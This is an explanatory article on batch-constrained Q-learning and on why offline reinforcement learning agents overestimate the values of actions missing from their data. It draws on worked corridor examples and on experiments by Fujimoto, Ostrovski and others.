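# Batch-constrained Q-learning and the problem of unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

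## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, which means learning how to act from a fixed dataset of past experience, without gathering more. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced it in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019) to address a failure they had observed in the standard algorithms of the time.

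Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, takes an action, observes the result and receives a number as a reward. Over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, ordinarily by trial and error. An offline agent cannot try anything, so it has to work out a good way of behaving solely from a record of what some other controller did. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning, hence the "batch" in BCQ. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer "offline" because "batch" can also describe a method that uses up one batch of data and then fetches another.

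### States, actions and returns

Take a small robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. At each step the robot moves one square left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. Last week somebody drove it by remote control, and the log holds four moves:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
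| 1 | right | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 1 |

The state s is the agent's situation, here the number of the square it is on. The action a is what the agent does, and r is the reward that follows. Each row of the log is a transition (s, a, r, s'), where s' is the next state. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

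A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either a single action or a probability for each action. The policy that produced the log, in this case the human driver's, is called the behaviour policy. In practice it is often a mixture of several policies, which may not be known exactly.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

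R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight from square 1 to the charger collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. If it starts from square 2 the return is 0.9, and from square 3 it is 1. Only discounting makes the return depend on how quickly the robot reaches the charger.

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the expected return when the agent acts optimally after taking a. In the corridor, Q*(2, right) is 0.9. Q*(2, left) is 0.729, because moving left takes the robot back to square 1, and it must then cross the whole corridor. An agent that knows Q* does not need to plan, because the best action in every state is the one with the highest value.

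### The Q-learning update

The optimal values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, turns that condition into a procedure for improving a rough guess. For each transition (s, a, r, s') the learner computes a target

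y = r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a')

and moves its current estimate part of the way there:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α y

where α, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The target itself contains an estimate, Q(s', a'), so the learner is correcting one guess with the help of another. The name for this is bootstrapping.

The reward r and the next state s' in the target come from the data, so the robot actually reached s'. The learner chooses the action a' by finding the one with the highest value under its current estimates, regardless of what the driver did next from s'. This makes Q-learning an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn about one policy (here, always taking the action with the highest estimated value) from data that another policy gathered.

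In the second row of the log, the robot went right from square 2 to square 3, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × the larger of Q(3, right) and Q(3, left). The log has a row for going right from square 3 but none for going left, because the driver never backed away from the charger. The maximum still includes Q(3, left), which keeps its initial value because no transition updates it. The proof that Q-learning converges on finite problems requires the learner to update every state-action pair infinitely often, as Riedmiller (2005) points out in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*. The learner cannot meet that requirement for a pair missing from the log, however long it trains.

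### Neural networks in place of tables

The corridor's table holds eight numbers. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, and a learner using one couldn't apply what it learned about one screen to another that looked almost the same. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. It takes the last four frames of an Atari game as input and outputs one value for each available action. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output for the recorded action and the Q-learning target. The same design outperformed earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 version covered 49 games.

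Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had a reputation for instability, and DQN used two techniques to reduce it. One is the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past transitions. The agent adds each new transition to the buffer and trains on small random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues argued that this lets each transition serve in many updates, that random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and that averaging over many past policies keeps the training data from shifting abruptly whenever the agent's preferred action changes.

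The other device is the target network. Each update to the network would otherwise change the targets as well as the predictions, so DQN computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network and refreshes the copy only at intervals. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), the target is r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a'; θ⁻), where θ⁻ is the frozen parameters.

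Neither device removes the bias that comes from taking a maximum. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates will on average be too high by 9/11, or about 0.8, because the maximum selects the action with the highest error. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured this effect in DQN and found that DQN sometimes vastly overestimated values, and that scores in some games fell when the overestimation began.

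### Continuous actions: actor and critic

DQN can search for the best action because an Atari controller offers at most 18 actions, but a robot arm takes a continuous force at each joint. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) explains why dividing each joint's range into a few settings is impractical. Seven joints with only three settings each already give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and fine control needs many more settings.

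Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains two networks. The critic is a Q-function that takes a state and an action and returns a value. The actor, μ, takes a state and returns a single action. The critic learns from the target r + γ Q'(s', μ'(s')), which uses the actor's action in place of a maximum over all actions. The primes on Q and μ mark slowly updated target copies of the networks. The actor learns by using the critic's gradient to shift its action in the direction that increases the estimated value. To explore, the agent adds random noise to the actor's output. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks.

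An actor that climbs the critic's estimates will also climb the critic's mistakes. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that DDPG overestimates values much as DQN does, and proposed a successor, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), with three changes:

- It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. This may push values too low, but an action with too low a value does less damage, since the actor simply avoids it.
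- It updates the actor only once for every two updates of the critics, so that the actor follows less noisy estimates.
- It adds a little clipped noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow spike in the critic has less influence.

On a simulated four-legged walker, TD3 reached an average return of 4,372, compared with 889 for a version of DDPG that the same researchers had retuned. The gap was much smaller on a running half-cheetah task (9,637 compared with 8,577). BCQ later used TD3's pair of critics.

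### Off-policy is not the same as offline

All of these algorithms are off-policy, so in principle they can learn from any dataset. Levine and colleagues describe a general Q-learning procedure that alternates between collecting some number of new transitions and training on the buffer. If the buffer is filled in advance and the number of new transitions is set to zero, the procedure becomes an offline algorithm.

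DQN and DDPG, however, earned their reputations on tasks where the agent kept collecting data as it trained. In the 2013 Atari experiments, the agent began by acting at random, but after the first million frames it took the action it currently rated highest nine times out of ten. Training ran for ten million frames and the buffer held only the latest million, so for most of the run the agent learned from data produced by a slightly older version of itself. Fujimoto and colleagues describe such data as near-on-policy and classify most modern off-policy algorithms as "growing batch" learning, an older term for learning in which the dataset expands as the agent trains. If such an agent overrates an action, it will soon take that action and add the disappointing result to its buffer. An offline agent can't correct its estimates this way because its dataset is fixed.

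Offline learning is of interest mostly in settings where collecting data is expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as an example. Clinicians would not test a half-trained policy on patients, but hospitals already have long records of treatments and their outcomes. A dialogue system that learns by trial and error needs a person for every trial, whereas a company may already have years of recorded conversations. Robots can practise, but practising in every home where they might work is impractical, and training on pooled logs from old tasks could reduce the practice they need. Image and speech recognition improved as their datasets grew, and researchers also hope that offline methods will let decision-making benefit from large datasets in the same way.

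### What people did before 2019

The simplest way to learn from a log is to copy its actions. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, ignoring the rewards. This can work well if the log comes from an expert, but otherwise the policy learns the recorded mistakes too. The corridor log contains one move left and one move right from square 2, so a cloned robot would turn back half the time when it reached that square. Its expected return from square 1 would be about 0.68, where 0.81 is possible. Q-learning on the same four rows, with its table initialised to zero, finds the better policy.

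Cloning has a second weakness even when every recorded action is correct. One wrong move can take the policy into situations the expert never recorded, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to err again. Let H be the number of steps in an episode and ε the policy's error rate on states like those in the dataset. Because of this weakness, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes, which Levine and colleagues take from earlier work by Ross and others, grows with H²ε. If the learner could visit states of its own choosing and get the correct action for each, the bound would grow with Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is about one in total.

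Fitted Q-iteration was the established offline method for learning from rewards. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) treat the problem as a series of ordinary regressions on the same set of transitions, with no particular assumption about how those transitions were collected. The Q-function starts at zero everywhere. Each round uses the previous round's Q-function to compute the target r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') for every transition, then fits a new function to those targets. The Q-values therefore take in rewards one step further ahead with each round. On the corridor log, the only nonzero value after the first round is Q(3, right) = 1. The second round adds Q(2, right) = 0.9, the third Q(1, right) = 0.81, and the fourth Q(2, left) = 0.729.

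With a table, the values of state-action pairs missing from the log would stay at zero. Regression estimates them by generalising from the logged pairs, and how wrong the estimates can be depends on the type of regression. The methods for which Ernst and colleagues proved convergence predict a weighted average of the training targets, with weights whose absolute values sum to one. The value of an unseen action can then be wrong, but its magnitude cannot exceed that of the largest target, so with γ below 1 and bounded rewards the values cannot grow without limit. Neural networks generally lack this guarantee.

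Learning from a fixed dataset can work well on small problems. Riedmiller used fitted Q-iteration to balance a simulated pole, with a small neural network whose output was limited to between 0 and 1. The training data came from episodes of random pushes, in which the pole fell after about six steps. With 50 episodes, 23 of 50 attempts produced a controller that kept the pole up for the full five minutes in every test, and with 200 episodes, all 50 did. The controllers were learned offline from very poor behaviour, but there were only three actions, and a random policy tries all of them. For the harder task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, Riedmiller had the learner collect new data with its current policy after every episode. He recommended this variant for cases where random actions do not yield a reasonable set of experiences.

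In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues claimed that DQN, DDPG and similar algorithms cannot learn from a fixed dataset unless the data resemble what their current policy would have collected. They attributed this to extrapolation error, the error in a value estimate caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the state-action pairs the learned policy would visit. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) is named after their remedy, which was to restrict the agent to actions like those in the data.

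## How unseen actions corrupt learned values

A Q-learning update takes the state, action, reward and next state s' from the dataset, but the learner chooses the next action a' using its own value estimates. If the dataset doesn't contain the pair (s', a'), the network still outputs a value for it, and that value goes into the target.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a neural network replaces the table in the corridor example, and training on the same log has correctly fitted Q(3, right) = 1. The network also returns a value for Q(3, left), the move missing from the log, using weights fitted to other moves. If that value is 1.3, it is too high. The true value is 0.81, since the robot would step back to square 2 and then need two more moves to reach the charger.

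The learner now draws the second row of the log:

1. The log supplies s = 2, a = right, r = 0 and s' = 3.
2. At square 3 the network's values are 1 for right and 1.3 for left, so the learner picks left as a'.
3. The target comes to 0 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, where the correct target is 0.9.
4. Training moves Q(2, right) towards 1.17.

The value of moving right from square 2 is wrong even though the log contains that move with the correct reward and next state. The error then spreads back to other moves. Q(1, right) moves towards 0.9 × 1.17 = 1.05 instead of 0.81, and Q(2, left) towards 0.95 instead of 0.729. Only the value of the final move onto the charger stays correct, because that move ends the run and its target contains no estimate.

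A robot that acts on these values moves left from square 3 and right from square 2, so it goes back and forth between them forever, never reaches the charger and earns a return of 0. Copying the log's actions would have earned about 0.68 on average from square 1.

DDPG has the same problem because its actor, which supplies a', learns to favour actions the critic rates highly. DDPG's actions are also continuous, so the dataset will almost never contain the exact action the actor proposes, and it matters whether it contains similar ones. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes unseen actions that lie between recorded ones from those that lie outside their range, where errors are much harder to control. The outputs of the usual networks, built from units called ReLUs, tend towards a straight line outside the range of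 their training data. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising up to the limit of the actions the robot can take.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, expressed the way errors pass from one pair to another as an inequality. Let ζ_k(s, a) be the distance between the estimate and the optimal value after k rounds of training, and let δ_k(s, a) be the error made in fitting the targets of round k. Then

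ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max_{a'} E_{s'}[ζ_{k−1}(s', a')]

where E_{s'} is the average over possible next states. Each pair can inherit, slightly discounted, the worst error among the actions available in the next state. If the fitting error were at most δ for every pair, the inherited errors would add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99. But training reduces the fitting error only on pairs in the dataset. For the others nothing reduces it directly, and the maximum in the inequality includes them.

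### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues attributed extrapolation error to three related causes, and a missing action is only one of them.

One source of error is absent data, where the dataset lacks the action whose value is being estimated. The size of the error depends on how much similar data the dataset contains and how well the network generalises from it. Without similar data, the estimate can be wrong by any amount. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the effect with linear regression. With more observations, the fitted line moves closer to the true one and the band of uncertainty around it narrows.

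Model bias affects actions that are in the log. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that moving right from square 3 fails one time in five. If the log contains only one attempt, and it succeeded, the learner will treat success as certain, however many times it trains on that row. More generally, Q-learning on a fixed dataset weights each possible next state by how often it follows in the data, which can differ from its true probability. The two are guaranteed to match only with unlimited data or in a deterministic environment, where one example of each move is enough.

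The remaining cause, training mismatch, can arise even when the data are sufficient. Deep Q-learning samples transitions uniformly, so a situation that makes up 1% of the dataset gets 1% of the weight in training. If the learned policy spends a third of its time in that situation, training will still have gone mostly towards accuracy in other situations. Reweighting the transitions by how often the learned policy would encounter them is an obvious remedy. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this can still fail when the state-action pairs the policy favours are missing from the dataset, because there are no transitions to reweight. They conclude that only some policies can be evaluated accurately from a given dataset.

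Later papers often use "extrapolation error" to mean only the overestimation of unseen actions' values. The 2019 definition also covers underestimates and poor value estimates for rare actions.

### Why the errors turn into overestimates

A guess that is too low usually does little harm. If the network had put Q(3, left) at 0.3 instead of 1.3, the learner would have picked right as a', and the target for Q(2, right) would have been the correct value of 0.9. Suppose the two guesses are equally likely. They average 0.8, close to the true value of 0.81, so the network's guesses have almost no bias. But the target is 1.17 half the time and 0.9 the other half, so it averages 1.035, which is 15% too high.

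The general statement, which Fujimoto and colleagues take from earlier work by Thrun and Schwartz in their paper on TD3, is

E[max_{a'} (Q(s', a') + ε)] ≥ max_{a'} Q(s', a')

where ε is an error that averages zero for each action. The section on DQN gave a case with ten equally good actions. Offline learning makes the effect worse in two ways. The errors on unseen actions can be far larger than those on familiar ones, and with continuous actions there are infinitely many candidates, any one of which may have the highest error.

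An actor then makes the problem worse. *SMAC* (2026) describes a loop in which an overestimate makes the target too high, and the resulting Q-values can reinforce the policy's preference for bad unseen actions. Those actions are then used to compute the next targets.

Online learning can correct overestimation, though it does not prevent it. A robot that could still move would try going left from square 3 and add a fifth row to its log: state 3, left, reward 0, next state 2. The target for Q(3, left) would be 0.9 × 1.17 = 1.05. That would lower the target for Q(2, right) to 0.95, and the next pass over the new row would put Q(3, left) at 0.85. This is below 1, so after a single move left, the robot would learn to turn right and reach the charger. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the same errors may even help an online agent, because they lead it to explore actions it knows little about.

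The correction is far from perfect. In the paper that introduced TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG overestimated values even while the agent was collecting its own data.

An offline agent has no such remedy. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that exploration can make online learning unsafe, whereas offline learning can be unsafe because the agent cannot check its extrapolations.

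### A value that depends on itself

In the corridor example, the guess of 1.3 stayed fixed while the other values adjusted to it. But a neural network computes all its values with shared weights, so raising the value of a logged action also tends to raise the values of unseen actions.

Imagine a single state and a dataset with a single transition, in which the action "stay" earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9 the true value of staying for ever is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. There is one other action, "leave", which the dataset does not contain. Suppose that it actually ends the run with a reward of 0, but that the network always values it at κ times the value of staying. If κ is above 1, the learner picks "leave" as a' every time, and writing Q for the value of staying, each update becomes

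Q ← 1 + 0.9κQ

Starting from zero, and moving all the way to the target each time, Q develops like this:

| Updates | κ = 1 | κ = 1.05 | κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 17.1 | 574 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 27,485 |
| Limit | 10 | 18.2 | none |

When κ = 1.05, the value settles at 1/(1 − 0.945), or about 18.2, so a 5% error in the relative value of one unseen action makes the value of the seen action 82% too high. When κ = 1.2, each update multiplies the previous value by 1.08 before adding the reward, and the value grows without limit. This happens whenever κ is at least 1/γ, which is about 1.11 here. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the threshold is about 1.01, and even κ = 1.005 gives a value of 198 when the true value is 100.

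If κ is above 1, the greedy agent leaves at once and earns nothing, no matter how far the values drift. If κ is below 1, the learner always picks "stay" and finds the correct value of 10.

Real networks do not keep κ constant, but Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a more general version of the same condition in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. Suppose a training step raises the network's value for a recorded pair by some amount and raises its value for the pair in the target by ρ times as much. If γρ is greater than 1, the target rises more than the estimate does, so the gap widens and each step is larger than the last. They call this self-excitation. With many transitions, a matrix of these influences replaces the single ratio, and training diverges if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

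In a ReLU network, changing the output at one point can change the output at a distant point even more. Yue and colleagues found that, in a two-layer network with two inputs, a change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. This ratio is well above the threshold for any usual discount factor. The effect also helps explain why the policy's preferred actions moved to the edge of the permitted range in their runs.

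Yue and colleagues' theory could predict when a run would fail. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, it implies that the reciprocal of the estimated value falls in a straight line, so the value becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. They fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a breakdown at step 605, the step at which the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers. Their analysis leaves out the slowly updated target networks that DDPG and similar algorithms use, so its predictions can't be assumed to hold for those algorithms in their usual form.

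The training loss can be zero even when the value estimates are wrong. At κ = 1.05, the estimate is 18.2 for "stay" and 19.1 for "leave". The target for "stay" is 1 + 0.9 × 19.1, which is also 18.2, so the loss is zero although the estimate is wrong by more than 8. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues proved in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) that infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data perfectly whenever the policy being evaluated would visit a state-action pair missing from the dataset.

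One example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second, not the step that follows. If the recorded step is given any value C and the missing step is given C/γ, the loss is zero but the recorded step's value is wrong by C. The recorded step can also have its correct value of zero and still produce a large loss, if the missing step's value is far from zero. The loss measures whether the estimates agree with one another, so it is a poor guide to their accuracy when relevant transitions are missing.

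### Wrong choices from correct values

Keeping unseen actions out of the targets would remove the feedback, but that alone would not produce a good policy. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that uses no neural network. It estimates Q(s, a) as a weighted average over the recorded transitions in which the agent took action a, giving more weight to transitions that started from states close to s.

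Their example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The only reward is 1, for taking a₁ in s₀. The best policy takes a₁ in s₀, which moves the agent to s₁, and then a₀, which brings it back. It collects rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The dataset holds just those two moves:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₁ | 1 | s₁ |
| s₁ | a₀ | 0 | s₀ |

Each action appears once, so its single example gets all the weight, whatever the state. In computing targets, the method considers only actions that the dataset contains for the next state. With γ = 0.9 this gives

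Q(any state, a₁) = 1 + 0.9 Q(s₁, a₀)

Q(any state, a₀) = 0 + 0.9 Q(s₀, a₁)

Substituting one equation into the other gives 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 for a₁ and 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 for a₀. These values are correct for the two recorded pairs. No target has used an unseen action, and the dataset contains only optimal behaviour.

When the agent acts in s₁, it compares the correct value of 4.74 for a₀ with the value of 5.26 for a₁, which the method has carried over from s₀. It chooses a₁, receives no reward and stays in s₁, where it makes the same choice again. Starting from s₀, it collects a total reward of 1, whereas the policy in the dataset would have collected 5.26.

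An unseen action can therefore distort the values of recorded actions when it enters the training target, and it can mislead the agent in the final choice of action even if those values are perfect. If the kernel method's targets had also included unseen actions, both problems would have occurred, and the two values would have risen to 10 and 9, as though the agent could collect the reward at every step instead of every other step.

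Deep networks show the second kind of harm as well. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports a test in which a network learned only from recorded pairs, with targets that used the behaviour policy's next action instead of the highest-valued one. The researchers then found the action the trained network valued most in each state and measured its size as a fraction of the largest possible action. In a dataset from the hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, and the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95. For a robotic hand the figures were 0.84 and 0.99, and in two maze datasets the average rose from 0.81 to 0.98 or more. The network gave its highest values to actions near the maximum size even though its targets excluded unseen actions.

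### DDPG on three fixed datasets

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters for DDPG, a standard algorithm, by training it on fixed data. They used three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. One DDPG agent, the behavioural agent, collected the data. A second started from its own random weights and learned from that data without acting in the environment.

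They ran each experiment with five random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the second agent for ten episodes without exploration noise to measure its return. To check its value estimates, they took 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, let the agent's current policy continue from each one to the end of the episode, and computed the discounted return.

The three datasets differed in how the behavioural agent gathered them:

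| Dataset | Source of the data | Second agent's returns | Second agent's value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Every transition from a DDPG agent's 1 million steps of training, with heavy exploration noise (0.5) | Well below the behavioural agent's | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | The growing buffer of a DDPG agent during 1 million steps of training, with ordinary noise (0.1); both agents train on it simultaneously | Well below the behavioural agent's | Divergent on Hopper, where the behavioural agent's stay stable |
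| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained expert | Fails to learn | Diverge rapidly |

The paper presents these results as learning curves and gives no table of final scores, so readers have to estimate the gaps from the graphs.

DDPG did badly even on the final buffer, which should have been the easiest case. The buffer covered a whole training run, from clumsy early attempts to competent behaviour, and the researchers had added heavy noise to vary the actions. Because the coverage was broad, missing data may not fully explain the failure. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that extrapolation error can persist even with sufficient data because networks forget what they learned earlier as training continues. Model bias probably played little part in any of the three experiments, because the simulated physics is deterministic.

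On the imitation data, the second agent had only good behaviour to learn from, because the experts were the best five of 15 trained DDPG agents. Such data is ideal for behaviour cloning, which performed best on it in a later comparison of methods. But it is risky for a value-based learner, because it contains almost no examples of what happens when the robot acts differently from the expert. The agent soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates rose sharply while its returns stayed poor.

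Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which resembles DDPG but learns a randomised policy. Trained on expert data from HalfCheetah, SAC obtained negative returns while its Q-values became enormous. Overfitting, the usual result of training a large network on too few examples, does not seem to explain this, because it should ease with more data and a larger dataset did not solve the problem. More expert episodes would mostly repeat the expert's own actions, so the learner would gain little information about other actions.

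The concurrent experiment produced what Fujimoto and colleagues called their most surprising result. Two agents ran the same algorithm and trained on the same buffer throughout, but they started with different weights, and only one, the behavioural agent, chose the actions that went into the buffer. On Hopper, the other agent did much worse in every trial. Poor data, a badly chosen algorithm or a shortage of transitions cannot explain this, since the behavioural agent learned well with the same algorithm and data.

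The mechanism described above could explain the failure. When the behavioural agent overrates an action, it tries that action, and the result enters the shared buffer. The second agent overrates different actions, and the buffer contains no tests of those unless the behavioural agent happens to try something similar. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that a difference between the two agents' initial policies was enough to cause the failure. The diverging value estimates are consistent with that account, but the experiment does not isolate the step at which the failure begins. A later, larger repetition of the experiment examined that question.

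The published paper's claim of failure covers both DQN and DDPG, but this set of tests used only DDPG. DQN appears later in the paper, in a comparison with BCQ, with each dimension of the action divided into ten settings to adapt it to robots. BCQ matched or outperformed the behavioural agent on all three datasets, so the data were good enough to learn from. This result does not show that every algorithm without BCQ's constraint must fail on them, and TD3 has since done well on similar data.

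## Whether bootstrapping is the cause

The usual explanation is that offline learning fails because bootstrapping carries errors about unseen actions into the values of recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues still gave this explanation in 2026. The concurrent experiment with two DDPG agents is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated that experiment on a much larger scale and then removed the suspected causes one at a time. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the failure worse but does not cause it.

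### An active and a passive agent

The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair went. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues paired two learning agents in a similar way, in a setup they called tandem learning. Both agents ran Double DQN, a variant of DQN that picks the next action a' with the current network but takes its value from the frozen copy. This reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. The two agents started from different random weights. The active agent played the game and stored its latest million transitions in a replay buffer, and both agents trained on the same batches from that buffer in the same order. The passive agent played only to measure its score, and those games were not added to the buffer.

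Each run lasted 200 million steps. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for its twin. The same happened on small control tasks such as balancing a pole, on a set of simplified Atari games, and with a large distributed agent called R2D2. The 2019 result was therefore not specific to DDPG or to simulated robots.

After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the 57 games. Some of these differences are harmless, because a single action often changes little in an Atari game. The two networks tended to give similar values to the action the active agent preferred, and less similar values to the alternatives. The passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so strong overestimation cannot explain any failures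 of the passive agent in the other 45 or so.

### Taking bootstrapping away

The Double DQN target is

y = r + γ Q̄(s', argmax_{a'} Q(s', a'))

where Q is the current network, which picks the action, and Q̄ is the frozen copy, which values it. The researchers let the active agent's networks take over one or both of these jobs in the passive agent's targets:

| Agent that picks a' | Agent that values a' | Passive agent's estimates compared with the active agent's |
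|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Higher |
| Passive | Active | About the same |
| Active | Passive | Lower |
| Active | Active | No higher |

The passive agent still scored far below the active one in all four arrangements, except in the easiest games, such as Pong. When the active agent did both jobs, the two agents trained towards exactly the same target values, and the active agent had learned to play well from them. The passive agent's bootstrapping from its own estimates thus accounted for its overestimation but for only a small part of its poor play.

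For example, suppose the corridor robot had the correct target for every move in its log. It would learn that moving right is worth 0.9 from square 2 and 1 from square 3, but nothing would correct its guess of 1.3 for moving left from square 3. It would still turn back at square 3 and never reach the charger.

The shared targets were themselves bootstrapped, though by another agent. Ostrovski and colleagues went further with a "forked" version of the experiment. They trained one agent normally for part of the run, then stopped training it and copied its weights into a passive agent. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore began as a competent player, with the same policy as the agent generating its data. Its scores collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

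In another version of the experiment, the copy trained on a frozen buffer of the last million transitions the original had collected while it was still learning. The scores still fell, but more slowly. The frozen buffer held fewer transitions than the endless supply from a fixed player, but they came from many successive versions of the agent and so probably included a wider range of actions.

The researchers then repeated the forked experiment with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action that the behaviour policy actually took next. SARSA therefore needs neither a maximum nor a value for an unseen action, but the copy's play collapsed just as badly. Finally, they removed bootstrapping and trained the copy by ordinary regression to predict the return that had followed each recorded action. Its predictions became more accurate while its play collapsed. A passive network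 trained this way from fresh random weights never played better than a random player.

A network can make good predictions on the data and still play badly, because the data contain so few examples of actions other than the one the original agent preferred. That agent was ε-greedy, meaning it took its preferred action except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it acted at random. With 18 actions and an ε of 1%, each of the other actions comes up about once in 1,800 visits to a state. If the network misjudges all of them by 0.5, its mean squared error rises by less than 0.0025. But the correct values of the two moves from square 3 of the corridor differ by only 0.19, so errors of 0.5 could easily reverse the robot's choice.

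### Changing the data and the network

If rare actions are the problem, data with more of them should help, and it did. A higher ε brought the passive agent's score closer to the active agent's, and a lower ε widened the gap. The comparison has to use relative scores because a higher ε also makes the active agent act more randomly and so play worse. In the forked experiment, where every copy started with the same skill, more random actions in the data also helped the copy keep that skill. Adding randomness to the game itself through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action, made no substantial difference. The researchers had not expected it to help, since it should not add new actions to the data.

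Giving the passive agent a larger buffer mostly delayed its decline. Other researchers had trained offline agents successfully on all 200 million steps of a DQN run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that the much larger dataset explained the difference.

Letting the passive agent play was far more effective, because an agent tests the actions it overrates when it plays. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of its training data came from its own games, and disappeared when half did.

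Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training does not explain its poor performance. Changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) from RMSProp to Adam improved both agents, but the gap between them remained.

In one test, the passive network used the active agent's first few layers and trained only the rest. It did better the more of these layers it used, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last of its five layers. The researchers took this as a sign that a deep network's freedom to generalise wrongly is part of the problem. The evidence is indirect, because the active agent's layers also contain what it learned from testing its own choices.

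In another test, the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action in each state, including those the active agent had not taken. This closed most of the gap, and all of it in some games. Values for the missing actions therefore narrowed the gap much more than better targets for the recorded actions did.

The researchers also varied the size of both networks on four small control tasks. According to the main text, the gap was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. The appendix reports the opposite for both width and depth, so this result is weak evidence.

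### What remains of the 2019 explanation

Ostrovski and colleagues blamed data in which important actions are rare, combined with a network that generalises wrongly to those actions. They conjectured that, without strong regularisation, deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution".

Much of the 2019 explanation still holds. Fujimoto and colleagues' definition of extrapolation error does not require bootstrapping, and their kernel example had already shown that an agent can choose badly even when its values are correct for every recorded state-action pair. BCQ's constraint also applies both to the targets and to the agent's final choice of action. The emphasis on contaminated targets and rapidly growing values needs revising.

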